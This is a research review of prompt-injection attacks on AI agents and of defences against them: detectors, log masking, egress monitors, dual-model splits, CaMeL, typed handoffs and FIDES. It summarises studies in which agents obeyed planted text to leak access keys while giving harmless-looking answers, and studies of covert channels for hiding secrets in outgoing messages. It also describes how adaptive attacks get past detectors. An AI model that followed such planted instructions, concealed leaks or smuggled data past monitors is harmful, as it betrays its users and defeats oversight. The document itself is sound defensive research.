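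The table also leaves out an attack that worked from a pull-request body on all four workflows tested, including runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attack fills the body to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and gets the agent to produce a very long response, which costs the project's owner about $1.11 per pull request. It asks the agent to keep working, so it contains no obviously foreign command for the agent to refuse.

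### Page titles and link previews

When a link appears in the conversation, many assistants immediately fetch the web page and add its title, description and some of its text to the prompt. The description sits in the page's code, so the user may never see it. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested whether an instruction in one of these fields could make an agent send a secret to an attacker.

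In every run, the user asked the agent to summarise a web page. Lan and colleagues planted text that presented a web request containing the user's access key as a required connectivity check. They put the text in one of four places and ran each version 30 times. The attack worked in all 30 runs when the text was in the page title, the body or the text of a link, and in 29 when it was in the description. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

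The agent contacted the attacker's server in 88% of all 480 attack runs, which included harder versions that split the secret into four pieces. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a user reading it would have seen no sign of the leak.

The title did as well as the body partly because the software cut every field to 500 characters, so the body had no advantage in length. The test shows that labeling text a "title" did not make this model treat it more cautiously, but not that a title is as useful to an attacker as a whole page.

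Lan and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call their success rates a lower bound because the planted wording was crude. They used one small model, with seven billion parameters, gave it almost no standing instructions and placed the secret directly in its prompt, a setup they themselves describe as favourable to the attacker. Most of the newer models in the GitInject tests refused similarly blunt requests in pull-request bodies, so the 88% is a poor guide to how a large current model would behave.

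### Error messages as advice

Error messages, like titles, can contain text written by an outsider. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a safer design for coding agents, treats a tool's output and error text as untrusted because an altered test program could plant instructions there. Shah's build-output attacks, described earlier, used a similar route.

Isbarov and colleagues built their own test case, in which the error message of a failing test included extra "deployment" steps. In all five runs, Claude repaired the code and then followed the steps, moving a release label to an unreviewed version. But the workflow included an instruction to carry out any deployment steps found in the error logs. The attack also worked only from the owner's account, and GitHub never started the workflow when the researchers tried it as outsiders.

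Error messages can also mislead agents when everyone involved is honest. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, found 3,001 error messages in 150 popular servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. Of these messages, 949 include instructions for what to do next. About half of those instructions depend on information unavailable to the server, such as whether the reader has a terminal. The advice often works for a human developer but is impossible to follow for an agent that can only call the server's tools.

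Xu and Wu then made a tool call fail in 168 test scenarios and varied only the error text. Five OpenAI models continued from the same saved point, three times for each text. The table gives the average share of tasks that the models still completed after two kinds of failure.

| Error text | Expired login | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed" | 61% | 59% |
| The cause only | 82% | 5% |
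| The cause, and a correct but general step | 84% | 6% |
| The cause, and the right tool to call | 84% | 88% |
| The cause, and the wrong tool to call | 81% | 66% |
| The cause, and a step the agent can't take | 45% | 8% |

In the expired-login tests, the agents had a login tool and had used it earlier in the conversation. When the message gave only the cause of the failure, they mostly logged in again. When it also recommended a terminal command, which they could not run, more than half the attempts failed to fix the problem. Removing the sentence that recommended the command restored the success rate to 82%, so the advice caused the drop.

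The results are stranger for rate limits, which cap how often a program may call a service. Models that learned only that the operation had failed often tried again, which worked immediately in this test, while models that learned the true cause nearly always stopped. Stopping is a sensible response to a real rate limit, so not every such case should count as a mistake. But the comparison shows that a short, accurate status message can reverse an agent's next action.

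The newest large model followed the unusable advice most literally. When the message added the terminal command, GPT-6 Astra's success rate on expired logins fell from 75% to 6%, while the older GPT-5.5's fell from 76% to 58%. In 48 of Astra's 68 failures, its final message left the repair to the user. Xu and Wu connect this to OpenAI's description of Astra as more attentive to written instructions and quicker to hand work back. That explanation fits the results, but all five models came from one company, and some users may want a model to ask them about a login problem.

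Error text made little difference when the agent's own call was at fault, for example when a required field was missing. In those four kinds of failure, no version of the text moved the success rate by more than four points from the plain "Operation failed". The model could see these mistakes in its own call, but it had to rely on the message to learn that a login had expired or a limit applied. An attacker trying to influence an agent through an error would presumably do best with a claim about something the agent can't see in its call.

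### The same error in a different place

The effect of an error also depends on where the software puts it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, comparing an error left in the tool's result with the same error restated in a note in the user's part of the conversation. Some versions added a sentence of guidance, for example that the failure was temporary and a retry should work.

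The first study used six models. When the error stayed in the tool's result, five of them rarely repeated a call after a temporary failure, with rates from 0% to 37%. When the error was in the note instead, those five acted correctly almost every time, even without the guidance.

That version of the note also replaced the record of the failed call, which caused problems for Llama models. Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after 95% of permanent failures when the error stayed in place, but after only 2% when the note replaced the failed call. Stronger wording didn't help the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which kept calling tools in all 60 cases despite an explicit order to stop. Keeping the failed call in the conversation and adding the note after it as a new message in the user's turn fixed the problem for both models.

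Woo and colleagues built this last arrangement into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with failing tools, it raised success on openly reported errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark. In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access. Without the change, two models reported the refusal in 67% and 50% of runs and sometimes invented a result file. With it, they reported the refusal in all 12 runs and invented nothing.

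These scores partly measure how well the model follows instructions, because the guidance usually specified the right action. The software also had to infer the type of each failure from its wording. On ToolMaze, it gave the correct guidance for 29.8% of the openly reported errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest.

Moving errors into the user's turn could create a security problem. The note repeats the original error word for word, and an outsider may have written part of that error. Software that restates errors to help an agent recover would then move the outsider's words from the tool result, which models are trained to treat as information, into the turn where the user's instructions normally appear.

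## Can scanning or masking remove the planted text?

Masking can remove planted text from logs if it covers every field outsiders can write to and the agent can do its job without reading those fields. Scanning for attacks is less reliable, because an attacker who can keep trying will often find wording the scanner misses.

Three kinds of filter can sit between a signal and an agent. A detector, usually a small language model, classifies text as an attack or as harmless. A normaliser strips or replaces odd characters and encodings, whatever the text means. A mask replaces everything an outsider wrote with a neutral placeholder, regardless of its content.

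### Detectors against attackers who adapt

The commercial guardrails in Shah's tests missed nearly all the planted log text, even though Shah had not tuned it to evade them. Attackers who do tune their text can also defeat detectors that block standard attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When attackers adapted, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

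In all the attacks, the attacker proposes some texts, tries them, scores the results, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with several automated methods and with more than 500 people, who competed for $20,000 in prizes. Against detectors, they used the human contestants and an automated search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts up to 800 times. The search had access to the detector's confidence score.

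The table shows the search results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, a simulated benchmark. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Detector | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median attempts before success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
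| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely and was the hardest to beat, but it removed so much harmless text that the agent completed only about half as many tasks. Prompt Guard barely disrupted ordinary work but did little to stop even the fixed attack.

Protect AI's detector missed one planted text that was written as a note about company policy. The note said that anyone rescheduling a calendar event had to log the change by deleting a temporary file. Nothing in the wording marks this as an attack, and the detector cannot check whether the company really has such a policy. A detector strict enough to catch the note would also flag many genuine ones.

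At least one human contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that people and the search both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because they are easy to add and stop some careless attacks.

An attacker planting text in a company's logs would rarely see a detector's score, so these figures probably overstate the chance of success. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker much less help in *AutoDojo*. A language model had six rounds to improve each text, with only the attack's success rate as feedback. Against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate from 0% to 28.0% with PIGuard and from 7.2% to 15.4% with Protect AI's detector. Against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, the rate with PIGuard rose only to 4.6%.

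The attack beat PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details. It succeeded in 54.2% when the action depended on the content, as when the user asked the agent to carry out everything on a to-do list. An agent told to read the logs and fix whatever is wrong is in a similar position, since the attacker's text can pass as part of the material it was asked to act on.

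Newer models resist planted text better even without a detector, but attackers who keep trying still get through. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, in which an adaptive attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 cooperating agents, with up to 320 attempts between them, to try to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's task. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66% of scenarios, while the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted in 1%. Most of these tool calls were harmless in themselves, so a model that refuses dangerous actions might do better against a real attack.

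Those tests measured the models alone, because Kurakin and colleagues had switched off Google's external filters. They left the filters on in a smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash, and a weaker version of the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The smaller test differs from the earlier ones in too many ways to show how much the filters helped.

### What normalisers can remove

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a thorough normaliser. It deletes invisible characters and control characters that reverse text direction. It also replaces look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "o" in an English word, and standardises spacing and the order of JSON fields.

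Normalising is useful against text that a human reviewer can't see, and it removes some disguises that might fool a detector. It doesn't affect a false diagnosis in plain English, which contains no odd characters. It could even help an attacker, because a normaliser that decoded web addresses would undo the URL encoding that sometimes spoiled the attack on the hotel-booking application.

Metere designed these rules for messages that an agent sends. Logs also contain real people's names, and replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones would corrupt some of those names.

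### How AIOpsShield masks a log

AIOpsShield, the defence built by Pasquini and colleagues, finds out where outsiders' text can appear in a system's records, then hides whatever appears there:

1. Before the agent goes into service, a crawler explores the application and lists the places that accept input. Engineers can add any that it misses.
2. The tool sends a unique marker string to every entry point, using the same software that delivers the attacks in AIOpsDoom.
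3. It searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including copies with changed capital letters or in base64, a common way of encoding data as plain characters.
4. It derives a template for each kind of entry that contains the marker. The template separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary, and labels any part that held the marker as untrusted.
5. When the agent later requests records, AIOpsShield compares them with the templates and replaces each untrusted part with a label such as "User#12".

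In one example, a log entry contains a time, an exception type, an error code and a username. Masking replaces only the username, because no other field came from outside. If an attacker tries to log in with a false diagnosis as the username, the agent sees that User#12 failed to log in. Human operators can still read the original entry.

For JSON records, ordinary software can work out the template. For less structured text, a language model writes a regular expression, a pattern that software can match against text. AIOpsShield gives the model five copies of the entry with different random characters in place of the marker, tests the resulting pattern on them, and sends the model any errors for it to correct. An outside attacker can't influence this step, because the model sees only test data.

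The process produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the online shop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded. Rewording can't help an attacker once a field is masked, so the adaptive methods that defeat detectors don't work there.

The rerun was an easy test in one respect, because the attack used the same crawler and request generator that had found the entry points during setup. It therefore mostly sent its text to places that already had templates. The result shows that masking works where a template exists, but it is much weaker evidence of how masking would perform against an attacker who looks for gaps with different tools.

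### Where the mask can fail

An attacker could look for an entry point that the setup missed. Pasquini and colleagues consider this unlikely after a thorough setup, because the defender can read the application's source code and an outsider usually can't. That advantage is smaller for open-source software. Some entry points would be hard for anyone to find in advance, such as a value that the application stores today and logs only when a rare fault occurs months later. A software update can also add log messages, so engineers would need to repeat the setup after each release.

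A missed entry matters because AIOpsShield changes only the records that match a template and passes everything else to the agent unchanged. A stricter mask could withhold unmatched records, but it would also hide new kinds of error, which may be what the agent needs to investigate.

Hostile input might also break a template. Pasquini and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the regular expressions are correct for every input, and recommend that people check them. Their published example matches any character in a username except a line break. If an application logged a username with its line break intact, that template would probably fail to match, and the text would reach the agent unmasked. An attacker might also imitate the punctuation between fields, so that part of the planted text ends up in a field the template treats as trusted. Choi and colleagues used a similar trick to make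 models treat part of one email as a second email. JSON records are safer here, because an ordinary parser separates the fields before masking.

Some records have no regular structure for a template to capture. The mask also offers no protection if the attacker controls one of the agent's tools or another input source, because the malicious text then arrives by a route the setup did not examine.

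### Which agents need the hidden text

Masking is practical only if the agent rarely needs to know what outsiders wrote. Pasquini and colleagues tested this with no attacker present. They ran an agent on each of 12 repair and diagnosis tasks three times with the AIOpsShield mask and three times without it. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the mask and 18 of 36 without it.

The difference is negligible, but the tasks were unlikely to reveal a problem. They covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database account, and neither depends on anything a visitor typed. The agent also failed five of the 12 tasks in every run, with or without the mask, so those tasks can't show whether the mask hurts its performance.

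Other faults do depend on the input. If a website crashes whenever a surname contains an apostrophe, an agent that sees only User#12 and User#31 can tell that some users are affected but not what they have in common. The agent would have to pass such cases to a person, who could find the cause in the original log.

Security agents would lose more from masking, because the text an intruder typed is often the main evidence of an intrusion. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against agents that investigate intrusions. Masking the intruder's text would protect these agents from manipulation, but it might also stop them from recognising the intrusion.

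Coding agents have a similar problem. In the build report described earlier, the contributor chose the file name and wrote the source line quoted in the log. An agent can't repair "File#3" unless its tools can translate the label back into the real name, and it will eventually have to read the contributor's code. An agent that answers bug reports has to read the outsider's text. Masking therefore suits agents that maintain a running service much better than agents whose job is to read what strangers write.

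### A monitor for outgoing messages

Metere's normaliser is part of a larger system, made by Metere's company, that is meant to stop secrets leaving an agent rather than instructions entering it. Metere assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and wants it to smuggle out a secret in ordinary-looking messages. The agent could hide the secret in the number of spaces between words, for example, or in a series of choices between synonyms.

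Every outgoing text passes through a series of stages. The normaliser comes first, so every later stage inspects text in a standard form. Other stages block passwords and similar secrets, and estimate how much hidden data a message could hold. The monitor counts that estimate against a budget for each recipient. Later stages collapse repeated spaces and punctuation, replace synonyms with one standard word, and control when messages leave. A language model can also rephrase the whole message.

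To measure what still gets through, Metere built 15 encoders, which are programs that hide data in text, images, sound or timing. An encoder hides a random bit X, the monitor processes the message, and a matching decoder produces its best guess, Y. The information that survives is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where p gives the probability of each value or pair of values. The result is one bit if the decoder always recovers X, and zero if its guesses have no connection with X.

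With all the stages enforced, no data hidden by the text and timing encoders got through. The default setting, which mostly avoids changes a reader would notice, reduced the surviving information by 60.2% on average. Under that setting, data hidden in spaces, punctuation, synonyms or base64 still passed intact, although the monitor flagged it every time.

A result of zero applies only to the encoders that Metere tried. For example, the synonym stage merges only the words on its list, so an encoder that used other words might still work. Metere also accepts that one bit always remains, since the agent can choose whether to send a message.

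The same measurement method would apply to incoming signals. A tester could write programs that try to send data through a masked log, then measure how much a decoder recovers from the version the agent sees. Some of the stages would also apply, including the normaliser and the fixed release times.

The stages that reword messages would not help much against a planted false diagnosis, because the harm comes from its meaning, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. Rewording does destroy a smuggled password hidden in choices that don't affect what a message means. The paraphrasing model would also have to read the attacker's text and could be misled by it, a risk that Metere acknowledges for outgoing messages.

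### What an attacker can still control after masking

A masked log still shows the agent which event occurred, such as a failed login or an attempt to follow a user who doesn't exist. An attacker can choose between those events by choosing which request to send. In one of Pasquini and colleagues' examples, the masked entry also keeps the client's network address, which an attacker can influence within limits.

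The log also records how often each event happened and in what order. An attacker can trigger three failed logins and then request a missing page, or request the missing page first. The agent needs to see these patterns to do its job, because a sudden run of errors is often the first sign of a fault.

AIOpsShield replaces values with labels such as "User#12" and always gives the same value the same label. An agent can therefore tell whether two hidden values are equal, which lets it distinguish one user who failed to log in a hundred times from a hundred users who each failed once. An attacker can produce either pattern by repeating or changing the username. The labels also stay the same between runs, so an attacker who reuses a username days later can make the same label reappear.

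## What is gained by letting only numbers and fixed choices through?

If only numbers and fixed choices reach the model that chooses an agent's actions, an attacker can't send that model a sentence. In three published case studies, this restriction stopped every planted command. It didn't measurably reduce performance in shopping and scheduling, but it led to about a third fewer successful repairs in a bug-fixing task. The attacker can still influence which number or choice the model receives.

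Letting only numbers and fixed choices through suits agents that masking doesn't suit, such as one that must act on a stranger's bug report. In these designs, a second model that has no tools reads the report.

### Splitting the agent in two

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the basic design. A planner model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the two models. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

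1. The planner tells the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name VAR1.
2. The planner asks for a summary of VAR1.
3. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the reply as VAR2.
4. The planner tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller replaces the name with the summary.

The planner handles the email and the summary by reference and reads neither. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may follow it, but that model can only write text, which the planner never sees.

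Willison allowed the planner to read the quarantined model's answer only when that model sorts text into a fixed set of categories and software checks that the answer is one of them. He still called the whole solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the planner would waste all the effort.

### How CaMeL checks values the planner can't read

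Splitting the planner from the quarantined model doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data the planner uses. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planner then sends the document to the attacker, even though the planted text never reached the planner.

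CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this problem. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program calls tools, and it calls the quarantined model in the same way when it needs to extract something from untrusted text. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which others.

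*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes the tags that make this tracking possible. The tags record where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. A policy might allow emails to known addresses and require the user's approval for any other. The tag on an address taken from the meeting notes records that source, so the attacker's address would fail the check.

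The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, says that prompt injection attacks are "not fully solved". Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who receive too many approval requests may start to approve everything.

The tags can also block legitimate work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models an assistant that answers an email with the help of a quarantined model. Without tags, an injection cannot add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model quote private notes in the reply the assistant was already going to send. With tags, the software blocks that reply, but it also blocks the legitimate one, because both depend on the private notes.

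### Tasks that a fixed plan rules out

CaMeL's planner writes its program before the agent reads any untrusted data, which works well if the necessary steps don't depend on the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contain. Sending the top three emails to a colleague is data-independent. Sending a summary of them is too, because the quarantined model can write the summary and the planner can forward it without reading it. Checking the emails for a meeting request, and creating a calendar entry if there is one, is data-dependent because the calendar step is needed only for some inboxes.

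By Costa and colleagues' count, data-dependent tasks make up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. Overall, only 20 of the 97 tasks are data-dependent, so a system can score fairly well without ever changing its plan.

*Trident* (2026) introduces a harder benchmark, in which part of the plan comes from untrusted content in 43 of 45 tasks. In one example, a caterer's email contains an invoice and several requests, and the user tells the agent to take care of them. With GPT-4.1 and no attack, CaMeL completed 7.4% of runs on this benchmark, compared with about 86% for an agent with no defence.

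The fixed plan accounts for only some of CaMeL's failures. CaMeL completed the task in 116 of 1,215 runs, counting those with and without attacks. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data, and in 377 the quarantined model failed to extract the information. The policies came from AgentDojo, so policies written for the new tasks might have done better.

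A planner can anticipate some situations by writing branches into the program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of each plan was fallback code that the agent didn't use in a given run. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

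This approach depends on the situations being predictable, as cookie banners mostly are. A bug report is much less predictable, since it could concern any of the thousands of files in a project.

### Letting typed values back to the planner

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, extended Willison's exception in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their quarantined model may send the planner four types of value: integers, floating-point numbers (which can have a fractional part), yes/no values, and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. It may combine several of these in a report, which they call a handoff. AI companies' "structured output" features force the model's answer into the required format. The planner can still pass free text by reference, as in Willison's design.

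They built three agents this way. One, the scheduling agent, arranges meetings by email. Its quarantined model reads the other person's messages and returns a list of proposed times, each chosen from a fixed set of one-hour slots. A description of the meeting goes into the calendar without the planner reading it.

The shopping agent's quarantined model gives each product review two integer scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The planner receives the number of reviews and the median of each score.

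Using the median limits how far one reviewer can move the combined score. Suppose five reviews have support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, with a median of 8. If the last reviewer plants text that changes a 9 to a 0, the median stays at 8, while the average would fall from 8.2 to 6.4. The protection is weak for a product with only one or two reviews, and it fails if one person writes most of a product's reviews. Passing on the number of reviews helps the planner discount small samples, although an attacker who posts many fake reviews also raises that number.

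Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for sorting files. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it contains an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could have done the same by sending a real invoice. The file also can't affect the answers about other files.

### The bug-repair report, field by field

The bug-repair agent has to learn much more from untrusted text. Its quarantined model reads the bug report, explores a copy of the project and fills in these fields:

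| Field | Permitted values | What it tells the repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bug category | 52 fixed choices | The kind of fault, such as a memory leak or an infinite loop |
| Fix scope | 3 fixed choices | Whether the repair is small and local, spread over several places, or complex |
| File index | An integer | Which file to look at, by its position in a sorted list of the project's files |
| Role | 8 fixed choices | Why the passage matters, for example because it may contain the bug or test for it |
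| Start line and end line | Two integers | Where the passage begins and ends |

The last three rows describe one region of code. The quarantined model determines the number of regions in the report, so the full report can carry far more information than a yes/no answer. For example, a complaint that a page always leaves out the last search result might become "off-by-one bug, small local fix, file 212, suspected source of the bug, lines 40 to 52".

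Jacob and colleagues then use the report as follows:

1. Software replaces each file index with the file's path.
2. A planner model reads the report, explores a clean copy of the project and writes three possible repair plans in ordinary English.
3. A quarantined judge model reads the original bug report and the quarantined model's own attempted repair. It compares the plans in pairs and returns only the number of the best one.
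4. The repair agent receives the report and the chosen plan, and repairs the bug in another clean copy.

The plans can safely contain sentences because the model that writes them has never seen the bug report. An attacker might take over the judge, but the judge can only choose among three plans that the attacker didn't write.

Replacing the file index with a path means the planner reads text again, which is safe only if no attacker has named a file in the project. The planner and the repair agent also read the source code directly, so the design protects against a hostile bug report but not against hostile code. It would therefore not be enough for the build report described earlier, where the outsider contributes the code.

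### Results in the three case studies

Each agent attempted its tasks with and without the defence, first under normal conditions and then under attack.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks succeeded, undefended | Attacks succeeded, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
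| Bug repair | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The apparent gains in shopping and scheduling are best read as no change, since they amount to three more purchases out of 500 and one more meeting out of 100. A meeting time fits naturally into a list of fixed slots, which may explain why the scheduling agent did no worse. The shopping result is less informative because the agent may have had little use for reviews in the first place. The simulated shop scored purchases on things like price and product features, and it had no reviews until Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o write some.

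The defended agent fixed 81 of 180 bugs, and the undefended agent fixed 123. Jacob and colleagues think this is because bug reports explain a lot in ordinary language. The typed report, for example, has no field for what the program should have done. The researchers also had to test extensively on a separate set of bugs to choose the fields, and a designer would probably have to repeat that work for each new kind of task.

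Some of the same researchers have since tried letting a little text through. In *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), the model that reads untrusted text sends the planner a short hint about what to do next. Software limits the hint's length and scans it for injections. Hu and colleagues argue that attacks on the newest models need long texts, so a short hint leaves too little room for one. They report that this design preserves more usefulness than stricter separation. However, its security depends on an observation about current models, and someone may find a short attack that works.

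Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest another compromise for coding agents. The agent would see only a formal description of outside code, with method names limited to, say, 30 characters. They think an injection would be unlikely to survive this, but do not claim that it would be impossible.

### Can an integer contain a command?

Jacob and colleagues argue that an instruction requires some free text, so an integer "cannot contain an injected command". The argument holds for commands written as readable text. If a planner receives only the number 7, none of the text in the review that produced it gets through, however cleverly the attacker worded it.

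But a long enough integer can encode a sentence, and the paper's definition allows any integer. The planner would have to decode the number and then treat the result as an instruction, which seems unlikely in ordinary use. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists "to prevent the possibility of decoding attacks", and the same reasoning supports a cap on each integer. The review scores already have a cap, and software could easily check that a file index refers to a real file and that a line number exists in that file.

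False information is a more practical worry. Jacob and colleagues exclude it from their threat model, reasoning that misleading an agent doesn't change its task. They acknowledge that an attacker could get the quarantined model to send irrelevant information and mislead the planner. The most effective log attacks described earlier worked similarly, by giving a false diagnosis. A typed report would remove the attacker's recommended repair, but its fields could still contain a false category and a false location.

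The tests don't measure that risk, because the planted texts were not adapted to the typed channel. One was a fake safety alert that told the shopping agent to leave the product page. Another asked the scheduling agent for the user's calendar entries, and the third asked the repair agent to create an unrelated file. The defended planners never received these requests, so the zeros are mainly evidence that the software kept the text out. An adapted attack might instead ask the quarantined model to score a product 0, or to blame a file unrelated to the bug. How often that would work is unknown.

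The scheduling test also counted a leak only if a marker phrase from the user's calendar appeared in the agent's emails. The other person can still learn which hours are free by proposing times and seeing which ones the agent accepts.

### FIDES: ordering types by capacity

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets a security policy treat a yes/no answer differently from a sentence. Each value carries a label showing whether it is trusted, who may read it and what type it has. The types are in order of how much information they can carry:

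yes/no ⊑ fixed choice ⊑ string

The symbol ⊑ means "is at or below". When the agent combines two values, the result takes the higher of the two types and is untrusted if either value was. A policy can forbid untrusted strings from influencing a consequential action, such as sending an email, but accept an untrusted yes/no value, which can carry only one bit.

FIDES can handle the data-dependent meeting task this way. The planner fetches the emails but receives only references to them. It has the quarantined model check whether they contain a meeting request and return a yes/no answer, which the planner reads. If yes, the planner has that model extract the details, and passes them to the calendar tool unread. The attacker has one bit of influence over whether the agent creates an event, but much more over what the event contains.

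The ordering compares types and doesn't add up how much information gets through. If a planner asks ten yes/no questions about the same email, the combined answers still have the type yes/no, although they can take 1,024 different values. A policy that checks only the type would accept them just as it would accept a single answer.

Costa and colleagues ran their attack tests without the feature that forces answers into a type, because they had found that most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the type ordering, but they do show that hiding text is not enough if the planner is allowed to reveal it. Without policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, compared with 152 against a basic agent. With the checks on, the researchers found no successful attacks after reviewing the benchmark's verdicts by hand.

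A person can also decide when the planner may read hidden text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, which builds on FIDES and can ask the user to endorse the text before the planner reads it. If the planner reads any hidden text without this endorsement, Prudentia treats everything the planner does afterwards as untrusted.

### Counting the answers

*Trident* describes a system whose planner can ask typed questions about untrusted text. Software counts each answer against a budget of bits, using one bit for a yes/no answer and more for a choice from a longer list. A separate model writes the security policy without seeing any untrusted data. The user must approve some actions that fall outside the policy, and the software blocks others.

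Trident with GPT-4.1 completed 60.7% of runs without an attack and 54.2% under attack, on the benchmark where CaMeL completed 7.4%. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. If the user approved every request, 4.1% of attacks succeeded, and the strongest attack designed against Trident raised this to 10.0%. The researchers set the budgets too high to affect these runs, so the results reflect the hidden text, the policies and the approvals rather than the counting.

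They also searched the planners' inputs for pieces of the planted text, which was 428 characters long. Undefended models typically received about 90% of it. No Trident planner received a piece longer than 46 characters, and the longer pieces were phrases that also appeared in runs without an attack or in the planner's own output.

The typed channel rarely caused a failure directly. The researchers examined 48 failed runs. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18, the quarantined model gave a wrong answer or the planner stopped too early. Only one run failed because the planner needed text it wasn't allowed to read. This suggests that better models could recover much of the lost performance, although a planner with access to the full text might have made fewer wrong choices.

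Reading untrusted text does help some models. When FIDES could ask for approval and its planner could read the text, it completed 75.2% of attacked runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 64.4% for Trident. With GPT-4.1, however, FIDES completed 36.6% and Trident 54.2%. Trident also costs 10 to 24 cents per run, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 cents for an undefended agent.

### What the split guarantees

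A plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted data provides control-flow integrity, which Foerster and colleagues define as a guarantee that the planner alone determines which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. Planted text therefore cannot add a step. The split between planner and quarantined model does not provide data-flow integrity, which would also stop the text from pushing the details of those steps, or the choice between branches, outside what the user authorised.

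Planted text can do serious harm even when it can't change an assistant's plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that plans to read today's calendar and email the schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the whole email. In another example, an assistant's plan contains only a command to find files and a command to move them, but planted text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

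CaMeL's policies restore some data-flow integrity by checking the details of each call, but this works only when those details are meaningful. A policy can check an email address against an approved list, but the position of a click on the screen is meaningless without information about what is displayed there. An attacker can also use branch steering, which makes an agent take a harmful branch that its approved plan already contains. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack in detail.

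In the typed designs, planners choose further steps after reading the typed values, so an attacker can influence which steps they choose but can't dictate a step in words. Strict control-flow integrity holds only if the planner writes every step and branch before the values arrive.

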